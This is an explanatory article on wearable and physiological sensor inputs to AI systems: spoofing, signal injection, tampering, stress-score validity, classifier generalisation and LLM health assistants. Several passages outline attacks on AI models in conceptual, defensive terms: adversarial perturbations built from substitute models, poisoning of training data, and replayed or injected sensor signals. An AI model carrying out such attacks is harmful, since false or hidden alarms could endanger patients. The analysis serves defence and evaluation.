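# Security of physiological and behavioural sensor inputs to AI systems: spoofing, misinterpretation and authentication

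## How AI systems read bodies and behaviour, and where the reading fails

Many AI systems take their input from the human body. Smartwatch software tracks the pulse, a headset turns brain waves into commands for a wheelchair, a camera in a car follows the driver's eyes, and a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a heart beats dangerously fast. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) groups much of this work under the name physiological computing. The term covers brain-computer interfaces, software that estimates emotions, automation that takes over tasks when an operator is overloaded, health monitoring, and biometrics, which recognises people by their bodily signals.

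Such a system is secure only if the signal comes from the right person at the right moment and the system draws a sound conclusion from it. An attacker can spoof the sensor, making it report a body state that is not there, or tamper with the data after measurement. Even without an attack, the sensor can malfunction or the model can misread the signal.

### What the sensors measure

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a sharp spike, and the time between spikes gives the heart rate. Most watches measure the pulse less directly, using photoplethysmography (PPG). They shine light into the skin and record how much returns, which changes slightly as each beat pushes more blood through the vessels. Heart rate variability (HRV) is how much the time between successive beats varies. Software can compute it from either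 signal, and many products use it as a sign of stress. Skin conductance, also known as electrodermal activity, is how easily a small current passes across the skin, and it rises with sweat.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Breathing radar works without contact, by sending radio waves towards the chest and calculating the chest's movement from the echo. Gaze cameras film the eyes to estimate where a person is looking. Some eye trackers also measure pupil width and how long the eye rests on one spot. Wu and colleagues report both as indicators of mental workload.

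None of these instruments measures stress, fear or attention. They measure voltage, light, moisture and movement, and the rest is inference.

### From heartbeat to action

When a person's heart beats, a pulse of blood reaches the wrist and changes how much light returns to the sensor in their watch. The sensor's light detector turns this change into a weak electrical signal. Circuits amplify the signal and filter out noise, and a converter turns it into numbers. Software on the watch then finds the beats and calculates a heart rate. The watch typically sends its data by Bluetooth to a phone, which can forward them over a cellular or WiFi network to a care centre, as *A survey on security and privacy issues in wearable health monitoring devices* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. A model on the watch, the phone or a server classifies the data, and the system then shows an alert,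 suggests a breathing exercise or calls for help.

*Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes how the watch detects a loss of pulse and tries to call the emergency services. The watch first looks for a sudden large drop in the pulsing part of the PPG signal while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, and the watch uses further light sources to check that no weak pulse remains. If all three checks agree, the watch shows two prompts, the second with sound. It attempts the call if the wearer stays unresponsive for 35 seconds. The analysis runs entirely on the watch, so the radio link matters only for the call.

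The extra checks keep false calls rare. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a consumer smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one unintended emergency call per 21.67 years of wear across two studies. The feature missed about 33% of simulated cardiac arrests.

Different failures enter this chain at different places.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Body and sensor surface | An imitation, such as an artificial pulse, takes the body's place | Presentation attack |
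| Sensor | A strap slips, or movement drowns the pulse | Sensor fault |
| Electronics | Energy from outside, such as radio waves, induces a false signal | Signal injection |
| Device software, radio link, phone or server | Someone changes or replaces the data after measurement | Tampering |
| Model | A genuine signal leads to a wrong conclusion about the person | Misinterpretation |

Spoofing covers both presentation attacks, which change the quantity in front of the sensor, and signal injection, which changes the sensor's reading without changing that quantity. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) excludes holding a flame to a thermometer from its definition of injection, because the flame does heat the thermometer. The definition includes using electromagnetic waves to alter a microphone's recording, because the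 sound in the room has not changed.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that once a reading is digital, cryptography can show which device sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way, but no comparable method exists for the measurement itself or the analog connection that carries it. A watch can therefore sign and encrypt a false heartbeat. The harm can be severe. They cite an experiment in which low-power signals caused implanted heart devices to withhold pacing and deliver shocks.

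It is much less clear how likely such attacks are outside a laboratory. In 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen knew of no openly reported case beyond the lab. In *SoK*, a systematic review of sensor hardware weaknesses, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still note doubts in other studies about whether the attacks are practical, but they conclude that combining several sensors or adding intelligent perception cannot completely defend a system.

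*Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* describes how optical sensors can lock on to the rhythm of a repeated movement and count it as the pulse. Walking significantly increased errors in every device tested except the Apple Watch 4. Reported heart rates tended to be too high during walking and too low during typing. *Measurement, Prediction, and Control of Individual Heart Rate Responses to Exercise* cites an optical reading of 118 beats per minute when the ECG showed 65.

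### Events, faults and attacks

A short formula separates these cases. It comes from Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, a benchmark for attacks on bedside monitors:

x = f(S, noise)

S is the person's bodily state, f is the process by which the sensor turns that state into data, and x is the reading. A real event, such as a heart attack or a sprint, changes S, which changes x. An attack sets x to a value the attacker chooses, without changing S. In causal inference notation, the event is do(S = s) and the attack is do(x = x′), where "do" marks a value imposed from outside the model. A fault also leaves S unchanged, but x drifts away from the true value because f stops working properly or the noise grows.

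Describing misinterpretation requires one more step, y = g(x), where g is the model and y is its conclusion about the person. In a misinterpretation, f has worked and the input x is sound, but g produces the wrong y.

Suppose a watch shows a heart rate of 140. The wearer may be running for a train, having a panic attack or suffering from a disordered heart rhythm; in each case S has changed and the reading is correct. The wearer may instead be strolling with a heart rate of 90 while the sensor tracks the swing of the arm rather than the pulse. Or an attacker may be sending a genuine recording from an earlier run as if it were current, which is called a replay attack. A common alarm rule for a racing heart, which Ugwuabonyi and Perkins use in their tests, requires a rate above 140 for seventeen beats in a row. Such a rule takes only x as its input, so a few more beats per minute would trigger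 it in all of these situations.

Several combinations of state and noise can produce the same reading, so f has no unique inverse. Google's engineers used this ambiguity to gather training data without waiting for enough volunteers to have cardiac arrests. They compared wrist signals from patients whose hearts stopped briefly during a defibrillator test with signals from people whose arm arteries were closed by a tourniquet. Shah and Sunshine report no significant difference in signal strength at pulse frequencies, so the team could use tourniquets to collect training data safely and in quantity. The same result means that a stopped heart and a blocked artery can produce the same reading in a wrist sensor.

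A system needs information from outside x to tell the cases apart. A motion sensor can show that the wearer is running. A second sensor on the same heart also helps, because a real event should appear in both signals, allowing for delay and noise, while an attack on one sensor leaves the other unchanged. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins call this an idealisation, because real sensors differ in sensitivity and delay.

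Attacks are harder to detect than faults because a broken sensor often produces values that no living body could produce, whereas an attacker can choose plausible ones. This kind of tampering is called false data injection. *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* (2018) adds that fault detection usually compares several sensors of the same kind, and a wearable system typically carries only one of each.

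### Why stress is a hard case

Exertion, fear, excitement and illness all change the same few signals, so they are hard to tell apart. Google's *How we trained Fitbit's Body Response feature to detect stress* describes an algorithm trained on data from volunteers who sat through a mock job interview and a surprise maths test in front of three judges. The algorithm looks for sudden changes in sweat, heart rate, HRV and skin temperature, and the device then invites the wearer to reflect, take a walk or do guided breathing. Google acknowledges that a first date or a big party produces many of the same signals. It switches the algorithm off during exercise because a workout would otherwise look like stress. Google's page for the newer Pixel Watch 4 describes an algorithm that detects "positive and negative stress, including excitement".

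A jump in resting heart rate may point to an infection, but Engadget's *How your smartwatch and AI might detect early signs of illness* notes that a bad night's sleep or a few extra drinks can also raise it. These overlapping causes help explain why a stress score can differ from the stress a wearer feels.

Whether better sensors would solve this depends on a dispute in psychology over whether each emotion has its own diagnostic pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and sweating among other things. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the idea that it does the "fingerprints hypothesis". Some theorists instead regard the variation between one instance of fear and the next as part of what fear is. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* sets out the case for distinct patterns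 and describes the question as contentious for over a century. If there are no such patterns, no model can reliably identify an emotion from bodily signals alone. Even if there are, a watch records only a few of the signals in which they would appear.

The second difficulty is that the person may be unable to correct the system. The Pixel Watch relies on the wearer's answer to stop a mistaken call, which works for people who are awake and well. In one study the prompts appeared 16 times and responsive users cleared 15 of them. The watch treats silence as a sign of emergency, which is reasonable for cardiac arrest because a conscious reply all but rules it out, but would be a poor rule for panic or confusion. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* reports three false alerts in hospital patients who could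 not have used a cancel option because they were sedated. A missed arrest is worse for an unconscious person, who cannot object when a faulty or falsified signal shows a healthy pulse.

False alarms also affect the people they are meant to protect. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, an analysis of a two-week trial with older stroke survivors, linked false warnings of an irregular heartbeat to lower perceived physical well-being and less confidence in managing chronic symptoms. The effect grew with the number of false alerts. Emergency services are affected too. The heise online article *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers* reports that Apple's accident detection set off false calls from ski resorts and rollercoasters.

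### Who attacks, and with what access

The wearer has the most complete access to the sensor and often the most obvious motive, to satisfy a monitor. A driver may want the attention warnings to stop, and an employee may want to look rested. But wearers have more difficulty controlling their own body's signals than controlling an object that imitates the body. In *PPG as a Bridge* (2026), a study of authentication by pulse, participants who tried to match a target heart rate struggled to lower their own, and exercise often raised it past the target.

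A partner or carer may know the passcode, charge the watch at night and manage the phone that receives the alerts. They could put the watch on someone else's wrist, change the account settings or silence a warning, whether to control the wearer, hide neglect or just get some sleep. Research on sensor attacks largely leaves out attackers within the household. Xiao and colleagues find that most studies assume the attacker has no physical access to the victim's sensor.

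A stranger may want to impersonate the device's owner. *PPG as a Bridge* considers a thief who wears a stolen device and presents his own pulse, and another who replays a leaked recording of the owner's pulse. Other strangers inject signals from a distance, either to make the sensor useless or to produce a particular false reading, and they can prepare by studying an identical device. An outsider can also study the AI itself. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who buys the commercial product, observes its answers to many inputs and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker then uses the substitute to compute an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that makes the original model give a wrong answer.

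An insider at the manufacturer or the hospital may already know the model's structure and parameters and so not need to work them out. Wu and colleagues regard this as the easiest setting for the attacker and potentially the most damaging. Insiders with access to the training data can also poison it, so that the model learns wrongly from the start. Control of the update server is another route, because wearable medical devices typically do not authenticate the software they receive, according to the 2018 study of data manipulation. The likely motives are sabotage and fraud, which require the same access.

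An attacker on the network does not need access to the patient or the device. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) lists three methods of attack: intercepting unencrypted health data, taking over the gateway through which a hospital's devices connect, and impersonating a wireless sensor. With any of these, an attacker could raise a false alarm or hide a real deterioration. The paper does not assume that the attacker knows which detector is in use.

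### Measures of detection

The false alarm rate, one of three figures that recur in studies of these attacks, is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. Suppose a detector checks a patient's signal in ten-second pieces, or 8,640 a day. If all are harmless and it flags 432 of them, its false alarm rate is 5%, which means an alarm about every three minutes. The term sometimes means the share of alarms that are false, which is 100% in this example, so it helps to know which definition a study uses.

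Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the scores without depending on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless cases score 0.5 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a ward would get, because that depends on the threshold.

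The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, so it depends on what that aim is. Suppose an attacker alters 50 recordings of normal heartbeats. A classifier mislabels 40 of them, including 15 that receive the specific wrong diagnosis the attacker wanted. The success rate is 80% if the aim is any wrong label and 30% if the aim is that diagnosis.

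## Smartwatch stress scores that do not match felt stress

A smartwatch's stress score can mislead its wearer even when nobody has tampered with the sensor or the data. This section covers those errors rather than the ones caused by deliberate changes to a recording. Garmin's score is a useful example because researchers have compared it with what hundreds of wearers said they felt.

### From pulse timing to a score

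The calculation starts with the gaps between heartbeats. A resting heart does not tick evenly, and four successive gaps might last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. A common measure of HRV, called RMSSD, squares the difference between each gap and the next, averages the squares and takes the square root:

RMSSD = √( mean of (Iₖ₊₁ − Iₖ)² )

I is the length of a gap and k is its place in the sequence. The differences here are 50, −60 and 50, which gives an RMSSD of about 54 milliseconds. Gaps of 700, 710, 700 and 705 milliseconds would give about 9 milliseconds. The second heart beats faster and more evenly, which is typical under stress. In *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection*, Calza-Metre and Borzì (2026) attribute this pattern to more activity in the autonomic nervous system's sympathetic branch, which readies the body for effort, and less in its parasympathetic branch,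 which calms the body.

According to Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level*, the device analyses HRV while the wearer is inactive and reports a score from 0 to 100. Scores up to 25 indicate a resting state, 26 to 50 low stress, 51 to 75 medium stress and 76 or more high stress. On the Vivosmart 4 wristband, an algorithm from the Finnish company Firstbeat produces a score every three minutes and, like Google's, switches off during physical activity, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* (2026). *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* (2021) reports that the score on the earlier Vivosmart 3 also took account of each user's physiological norm. Garmin advises people to wear the watch in bed because stress is usually lowest during sleep, which gives the algorithm the bottom of the wearer's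 range.

This chain depends on several assumptions. One is that the sensor times the beats correctly. Small errors matter because RMSSD squares the differences. If the sensor missed the third beat in the first example, two gaps would merge into one of 1,640 milliseconds and RMSSD would rise from 54 to 820. Software can discard a gap that long, but it misses subtler errors. *62 Garmin Devices Failed to Track HRV Accurately Against a Clinical ECG* (the5krunner, 2026), a blogger's account of a day-long comparison, reports tolerable agreement while people sat, lay or slept, and much worse agreement when they walked, stood up or shifted position.

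For the score to indicate stress, low variability must also come from arousal, and that arousal must be stress. According to the nurse study, posture and time of day may still affect the score. Withholding scores during movement rules out most exertion, but a wearer who is delighted while sitting still could be scored as stressed.

### Three months of scores and surveys

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, tested the last assumption on students in the Netherlands. For 85 days the students wore a Vivosmart 4 and answered four short surveys a day on their phones, plus one each Sunday, for up to 352 in all. They rated "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept. Of the 1,193 students, the team analysed only those with at least a quarter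 of their data points usable, which left 781 for tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

The team averaged the watch's stress scores over the half hour around each survey. For tiredness they used Garmin's "body battery", an estimate from 0 to 100 of how much energy the wearer has left, and for sleep they used the hours the watch recorded. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates one relationship for the whole group and lets each person depart from it:

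yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + β₂x̄ᵢ + β₃dᵢₜ + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢ(xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + eᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the watch's value for person i at survey t, xᵢₜ is the answer that person gave, and x̄ᵢ is their average answer. The key term is β₁, the change in the watch's value when people report one point more than is usual for them. The model subtracts each person's average because one student may answer 4 where another would answer 2. β₂ compares people with one another, β₃ covers the time of day (d), u₀ᵢ and u₁ᵢ give each person their own level and slope, and eᵢₜ is the residual. The sleep model omits time of day because there is only one value per night.

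| What students reported | Watch measure | Students | Change per survey point (95% interval) | Standardised effect | Standard deviation of personal slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | 730 | +0.49 points (0.35 to 0.63) | 0.026 | 1.29 |
| Tiredness | Body battery | 781 | −1.55 points (−1.68 to −1.42) | −0.082 | 1.62 |
| Sleep quality | Hours slept | 709 | +0.33 hours (0.31 to 0.35) | 0.26 | 0.21 |

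The minus sign for tiredness is expected, since a tired person should have a low battery. In standardised effects, which put all three rows on one scale, the link for sleep is ten times as strong as the link for stress. One extra point of sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of sleep. By contrast, an average student who went from "not at all" to "very much" stressed, the full survey scale, would gain about three points out of 100 on the watch.

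An average this small could hide a group of people for whom the score works well, so the spread matters. The model assumes that personal slopes follow a bell curve. With a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29, about 95% of students have slopes between −2.0 and 3.0. About 35% have slopes below zero, meaning that their score would tend to drop as felt stress rose. By the same calculation, about 17% of students have slopes in the opposite direction from the one expected for tiredness, and 6% for sleep. Even for a student with a slope of 3.0, the score would rise only 18 points from the bottom of the survey scale to the top, less than the width of one of Garmin's four brackets.

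Time of day had a far larger effect. Scores were about 19 points higher at midday and about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. The fixed part of the model, which leaves out personal differences, explained 13% of the variation in stress scores with time of day included and 0.1% without it. Students who felt more stressed on average did not have clearly higher scores than their peers, since the interval for β₂ just included zero. An employer who ranked staff by their average score would learn little about who felt stressed.

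Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 combinations of time window and timing, and β₁ stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. Using the peak score instead of the mean helped slightly. Age, gender and depressive symptoms made no significant difference to the link for stress. Season may have made a difference, though the team can only speculate about why. The link for stress was weaker in the two cohorts that took part in summer, and zero on average in one of them, while the links for tiredness and sleep were stronger in both.

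### Why the score and the survey disagree

Eiko Fried, who co-wrote the study, suggests in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* that the watch may measure arousal of any kind, pleasant or not. If half of a student's high scores come from exams and half from parties, the scores will barely follow reported stress, however accurate the sensor is. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier research that linked such measures to both pleasant and unpleasant moods in daily life.

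Bodily stress and felt stress may also be different things. In a vaccination study that the team cites, heart rate and stress scores from the same Garmin model rose after the injection even in people who reported no side effects, as their bodies responded to the vaccine. If so, the watch and the survey can both be right, but neither can substitute for the other.

The mismatch may instead come from noise in both measures. Almost 57% of the stress scores were between 0 and 25, with a cluster at exactly 25, the highest score Garmin counts as rest. The team suspects that the algorithm may keep scores low to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed, but they cannot check because Firstbeat has not published enough detail for anyone to reproduce the calculation. The survey was also limited because it measured stress with a single question, and the average answer was only 2.43 out of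 7, which left little room for low-stress moments to differ.

Noisy survey answers probably don't fully explain the mismatch, because the same students' one-line answers about sleep did match the watch. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch et al., 2025) gives better evidence against Garmin's formula. Sixty people rested and did mentally stressful tasks while wearing both a Vivosmart 4 and a chest strap that records an ECG. Garmin's score differed between stress and rest and correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from the strap, so it does track physiological changes. But plain heart rate had the strongest association with how stressed people said they were, which Garmin's score predicted only marginally. Calculating the score from the pulse therefore seems to lose some information about felt stress. Heart rate might do much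 worse on an ordinary working day, though, because the laboratory removes most of the other things that raise it, such as coffee, climbing stairs and excitement at good news.

A better formula based on HRV alone may not help much either. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues compared 39 adults' overnight HRV with their daily reports of stress over three months. HRV averaged 63.5 milliseconds when people reported stress and 63.1 when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. An overnight average could, however, miss stress that lasted only an afternoon.

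None of these studies cleanly separates the possible explanations for the mismatch. Separating them would need surveys that ask about excitement and physical strain as well as stress, and raw heartbeat timings instead of the watch's stress score.

Siepe and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. About a third of the survey answers and 42% of the watch's stress values were missing for a typical participant. Four in five participants were women, the average age was 22.5, and the project excluded people with moderate or severe depression or certain other mental health problems. The researchers also emphasise that the score could still help to predict a person's later health because it contains information that surveys do not. Leiden University makes a stronger claim than the researchers do, reporting that wearers rarely felt stressed when the watch indicated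 stress, but a slope near zero means that people felt about equally stressed whether the score was high or low.

### From the laboratory to new people and daily life

Researchers who train their own classifiers can go beyond Garmin's formula by adding skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. Many use a public dataset called WESAD, for which fifteen graduate students read quietly for 20 minutes, then gave an impromptu speech to a panel and did mental subtraction. Recordings from the speech and subtraction are labelled as stress and those from the reading as calm, so the labels describe the task rather than what each student felt.

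The score of such a classifier depends heavily on how the researchers divide their data. Calza-Metre and Borzì cut their signals into 45-second windows, each overlapping the next by 75%. Shuffling such windows at random puts near-copies in both the training set and the test set. A classifier can also score higher when it is tested on people whose data it was trained on. Suppose one participant's heart rate is 60 at rest and 80 under stress, while another's is 80 at rest. A classifier trained on both can use other differences between them, such as skin temperature, to in effect apply a separate threshold to each. It cannot do that for a new person whose heart rate is 80.

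Leave-one-subject-out testing removes these shortcuts. With fifteen participants, the researcher trains the classifier on fourteen, tests it on the fifteenth, and repeats this until each participant has been left out once. Accuracy falls because the classifier now needs patterns that hold across people, as it would when a customer puts on a new watch. According to earlier surveys that Calza-Metre and Borzì cite, the same classifier can exceed 90% accuracy when the test includes people from the training data and drop below 70% on the same dataset when it does not.

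*Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (Shahriar, 2025) reports larger drops in accuracy on three datasets: from 0.96 to 0.71 for telling stress from two kinds of exercise, from 0.98 to 0.63 for predicting exam performance, and from 0.99 to 0.50 for detecting mental effort. In the exam data, each of the ten students is labelled either a high or a low performer throughout, so a classifier could get the label right by recognising the student. However, the preprint states that its ordinary test also kept people separate, which makes such large drops hard to explain, so they are better treated as a warning than as a measurement. Accuracy also varied widely between students, from above 0.85 for some to below 0.40 for others.

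A stricter test changes the whole dataset. Calza-Metre and Borzì used four datasets recorded with the same research wristband, the Empatica E4, so differences in hardware could not explain a poor result. Besides WESAD, they cover people building Lego and doing arithmetic under pressure, drivers in and around Tunis, and students speaking in public. Performance is given as an F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right (P) with the share of stress that the classifier catches (R):

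F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Deep-learning models had F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.96 when tested on people from the same dataset who were not in their training data. Their scores fell by 21% on average when they were tested on a different dataset. Transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to the new dataset, recovered part of the loss.

Some of that loss may come from the labels. For the drivers, an observer in the back seat rated stress continuously, and Calza-Metre and Borzì counted only ratings of at least 0.75 out of 1 as stress. For the public speakers, the cut-off was 0.20. They chose the cut-offs partly to get enough examples of both stress and non-stress in each dataset. A model trained on one group may fail on another because stress was defined differently, even if their bodies respond alike. The type of stress also matters. In earlier work cited by Calza-Metre and Borzì, models trained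 on social stress transferred better to other social situations than to arithmetic.

Daily life adds movement and unplanned events. One study in their review tested a method called cStress on 24 people in the laboratory and on 20 people over a week of daily life. Measured against the participants' own reports, accuracy was about 90% in the laboratory and about 70% outside it. Another team did better by giving the model context, such as activity, posture and phone use, which reduced false positives.

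Results also depend on where a model is trained and where it is tested. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 model designs on 19 emotion datasets with skin conductance and PPG. Models trained on real-life recordings reached an F1 score of 0.79 on laboratory data, which suggests that messy training data can prepare a model for clean data. Companies usually do the reverse, training models in the laboratory and selling them to people outside it. The method also rescales each participant's features to that person's own minimum and maximum, which are not available when someone first puts on a watch.

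In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied people in treatment for opioid addiction, whose stress responses can differ before and after their daily dose of methadone. A classifier fitted to one state may misclassify the same person's stress a few hours later. Their method finds the parts of a neural network that matter for each training participant and keeps those that the participants have in common. They trained it only on healthy people, tested it on seven datasets, including two from unrestricted daily life, and report that it consistently beat existing methods.

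The opposite strategy is to adapt to the individual. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) describes a model that looks up similar moments in the wearer's past recordings, which the wearer does not have to label. This gave a modest improvement on WESAD, a dataset from fifteen people in a laboratory, raising accuracy by 3.92% and F1 by 4.76%.

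### How many alerts are right

Even a classifier that kept its laboratory accuracy would send many false alerts, because most of the day is not stressful. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of stressful windows, and 90% specificity, meaning that it stays silent in 90% of calm ones. Suppose also that 5% of windows are stressful. Out of 1,000 windows, 50 are stressful and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 calm windows. That makes 140 alerts, of which 45 are right:

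0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

About 32% of alerts are correct, although the false alarm rate is only 10%. With one window every three minutes over a 16-hour day, the wearer would get about 14 correct alerts and 30 false ones.

This problem is hard to see in laboratory experiments because they contain so much stress. In the version of WESAD that Simon and Chetouani used, 30% of windows were stress and 54% were baseline. If the same detector had to tell only those two apart, 83% of its alerts would be right. The difference is due only to how common stress is.

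If sensitivity and specificity both fell to 70%, in line with the accuracy of cStress in daily life, only about 11% of alerts would be right at the 5% rate. With sensitivity at 90%, specificity would have to be above 95% for half of the alerts to be right. Some health assistants turn stress scores into advice, so a false alert may lead them to suggest that the wearer rest or cancel plans.

A designer could have the watch send an alert only after it scores several measurement windows in a row as stressful. This would filter out isolated errors, such as a misread beat. It would work less well against a fever or a long, happy party, either of which can keep heart rate up for hours.

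## Health assistants that interpret wearable data with a language model

Wearers who see only a stress score have to decide for themselves what it means. Several companies now pass such data to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text, which writes an explanation or advice. A wearer who would ignore a score of 60 might well act on a paragraph explaining that they are run down and should rest. That paragraph depends on the sensor data, but the model doesn't receive much of the information needed to assess those data.

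### Products and research systems in late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate health area in the company's chatbot in January. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the wider release on 23 July. Adults in the US, on free and paid plans, can connect Apple Health and their medical records, and the chatbot can then use them in any conversation with the user's permission. OpenAI extended this use beyond the dedicated area because more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, adds that the chatbot may send an unprompted update when it detects a new trend in the Apple Health data. An update about a false trend could therefore reach someone who had not asked about their health.

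Google's Health Coach uses the company's Gemini model, and Engadget reports that Oura and Whoop have also introduced AI advisers. Google's Health Guardian, a suite of tracking features, includes a monthly report on blood pressure trends. According to *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026), the small print describes the blood pressure feature as "for general wellness and informational purposes only".

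Several research systems do some of the analysis outside the LLM. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes WEQA, which uses an LLM to plan the work, runs separate sensor tools and checks the evidence for an answer against outside knowledge. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes Google's SensorFM, a model trained on sensor data. Its output goes to a health coach, so the coach does not have to rely on the wearable data alone. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, also from Google, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) calculate a "health age" with a fixed formula and simulate how it would change if the person slept or walked more. An LLM then writes the coaching plan.

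### From the wrist to the prompt

The watch first reduces a waveform to beat timings, and the vendor's software then turns these into a nightly heart rate variability (HRV) figure or a recovery score. A slipping strap would be visible in the waveform but cannot be detected from a nightly average.

The average then moves to a health data store on the phone. Data from Garmin, Oura and Whoop devices reach ChatGPT through Apple Health, and OpenAI warns that some proprietary scores may not transfer. A user may therefore ask about a recovery score that the chatbot has not received and get an answer based on other numbers.

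Finally, software writes the data into the prompt, the text that the model works from. For example, *WearableQA*, a benchmark from Meta (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses prompts that contain up to 500 days of one person's history, with up to 16 daily values such as resting heart rate, HRV, steps, sleep duration and average stress level. None of the 16 records how long the person wore the device, how clean the signal was or which watch produced it. An HRV of 34 milliseconds looks the same whether it was calculated from seven hours of clean pulse data or forty minutes.

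SensorFM can fill gaps in sensor data with reconstructed values. This may improve daily estimates, but an assistant cannot distinguish a reconstructed value from a measurement unless it is labelled. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), a review, warns that reasoning through text may become unstable when the sensor stream is noisy.

### Different answers to the same question

In January 2026 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave an early version of ChatGPT Health access to ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) reprints his account. He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and the chatbot gave him an F, although his doctor considered him at very low risk of a heart attack. The grade rose to a D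 when he added his medical records, and varied between F and B when he repeated the question. Anthropic's Claude, which can also import Apple Health data, gave him grades between C and B−.

Part of the problem was that ChatGPT treated rough estimates as accurate measurements. It relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring this properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be low by an average of 13%. Fowler's resting heart rate also jumped whenever he got a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his health.

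The test involved only one man, and letter grades for heart health have no agreed scale, so some variation is unsurprising. But an F would lead most people to act very differently than a B would. OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the variation, and the July release uses newer models.

Lee and colleagues at Google tested repeatability more systematically. They asked an LLM to estimate people's health age from wearable data and repeated each request. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (R), which compares the real spread between people with the noise between runs:

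R = σ²(people) / (σ²(people) + σ²(runs))

An R of 1 means repeated runs keep people in the same relative positions, and an R near 0 means the differences between people are mostly noise. R for a single run ranged from 0.09 to 0.54, depending on the inputs and on the model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its word choice. On average, one person's estimates had a standard deviation of between 1.35 and 3.54 years across runs. The gap between real age and the formula's health age had a standard deviation of 3 years in a cohort of 2,780 people, so asking the LLM again could change a person's result about as much as a real difference in health would.

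Averaging several runs helps. The reliability of an average of k runs is

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Three runs raise 0.54 to 0.78, which matches the team's result. Reaching 0.9 would take between eight and 91 runs.

However, averaging cannot correct an error that every run shares. The LLM's estimates correlated only weakly with a standard score of cardiovascular health (0.10 to 0.21, ignoring the sign), while the formula's correlation was 0.51. The formula multiplies risks taken from published studies and always gives the same answer for the same input, even when that input is wrong. If a new watch reports a resting heart rate of 70 instead of 60, the formula raises the estimated risk by 5.6%.

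### Calculation and explanation

*WearableQA* uses 4,084 multiple-choice questions to test two skills separately, calculating from the data and interpreting the result medically. The 14 models scored between 19.6% and 72.9% overall, compared with 10% for guessing. All but one did better at interpretation than at calculation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% on interpretation and 45.0% on calculation, and its overall score rose from 51.2% to 71.3% when it could run Python code. Replacing the text with charts lowered the score to 37% or less.

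Some models also seem to rely on general knowledge instead of the data. When asked how strongly two signals were linked in one person's data, GPT-5.4 was right 63% of the time for pairs related by definition, such as steps and active calories. It was right 15% of the time for equally strong links that it had to find in the data, such as the one between resting heart rate and stress level. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and 94%, so not all LLMs have this weakness.

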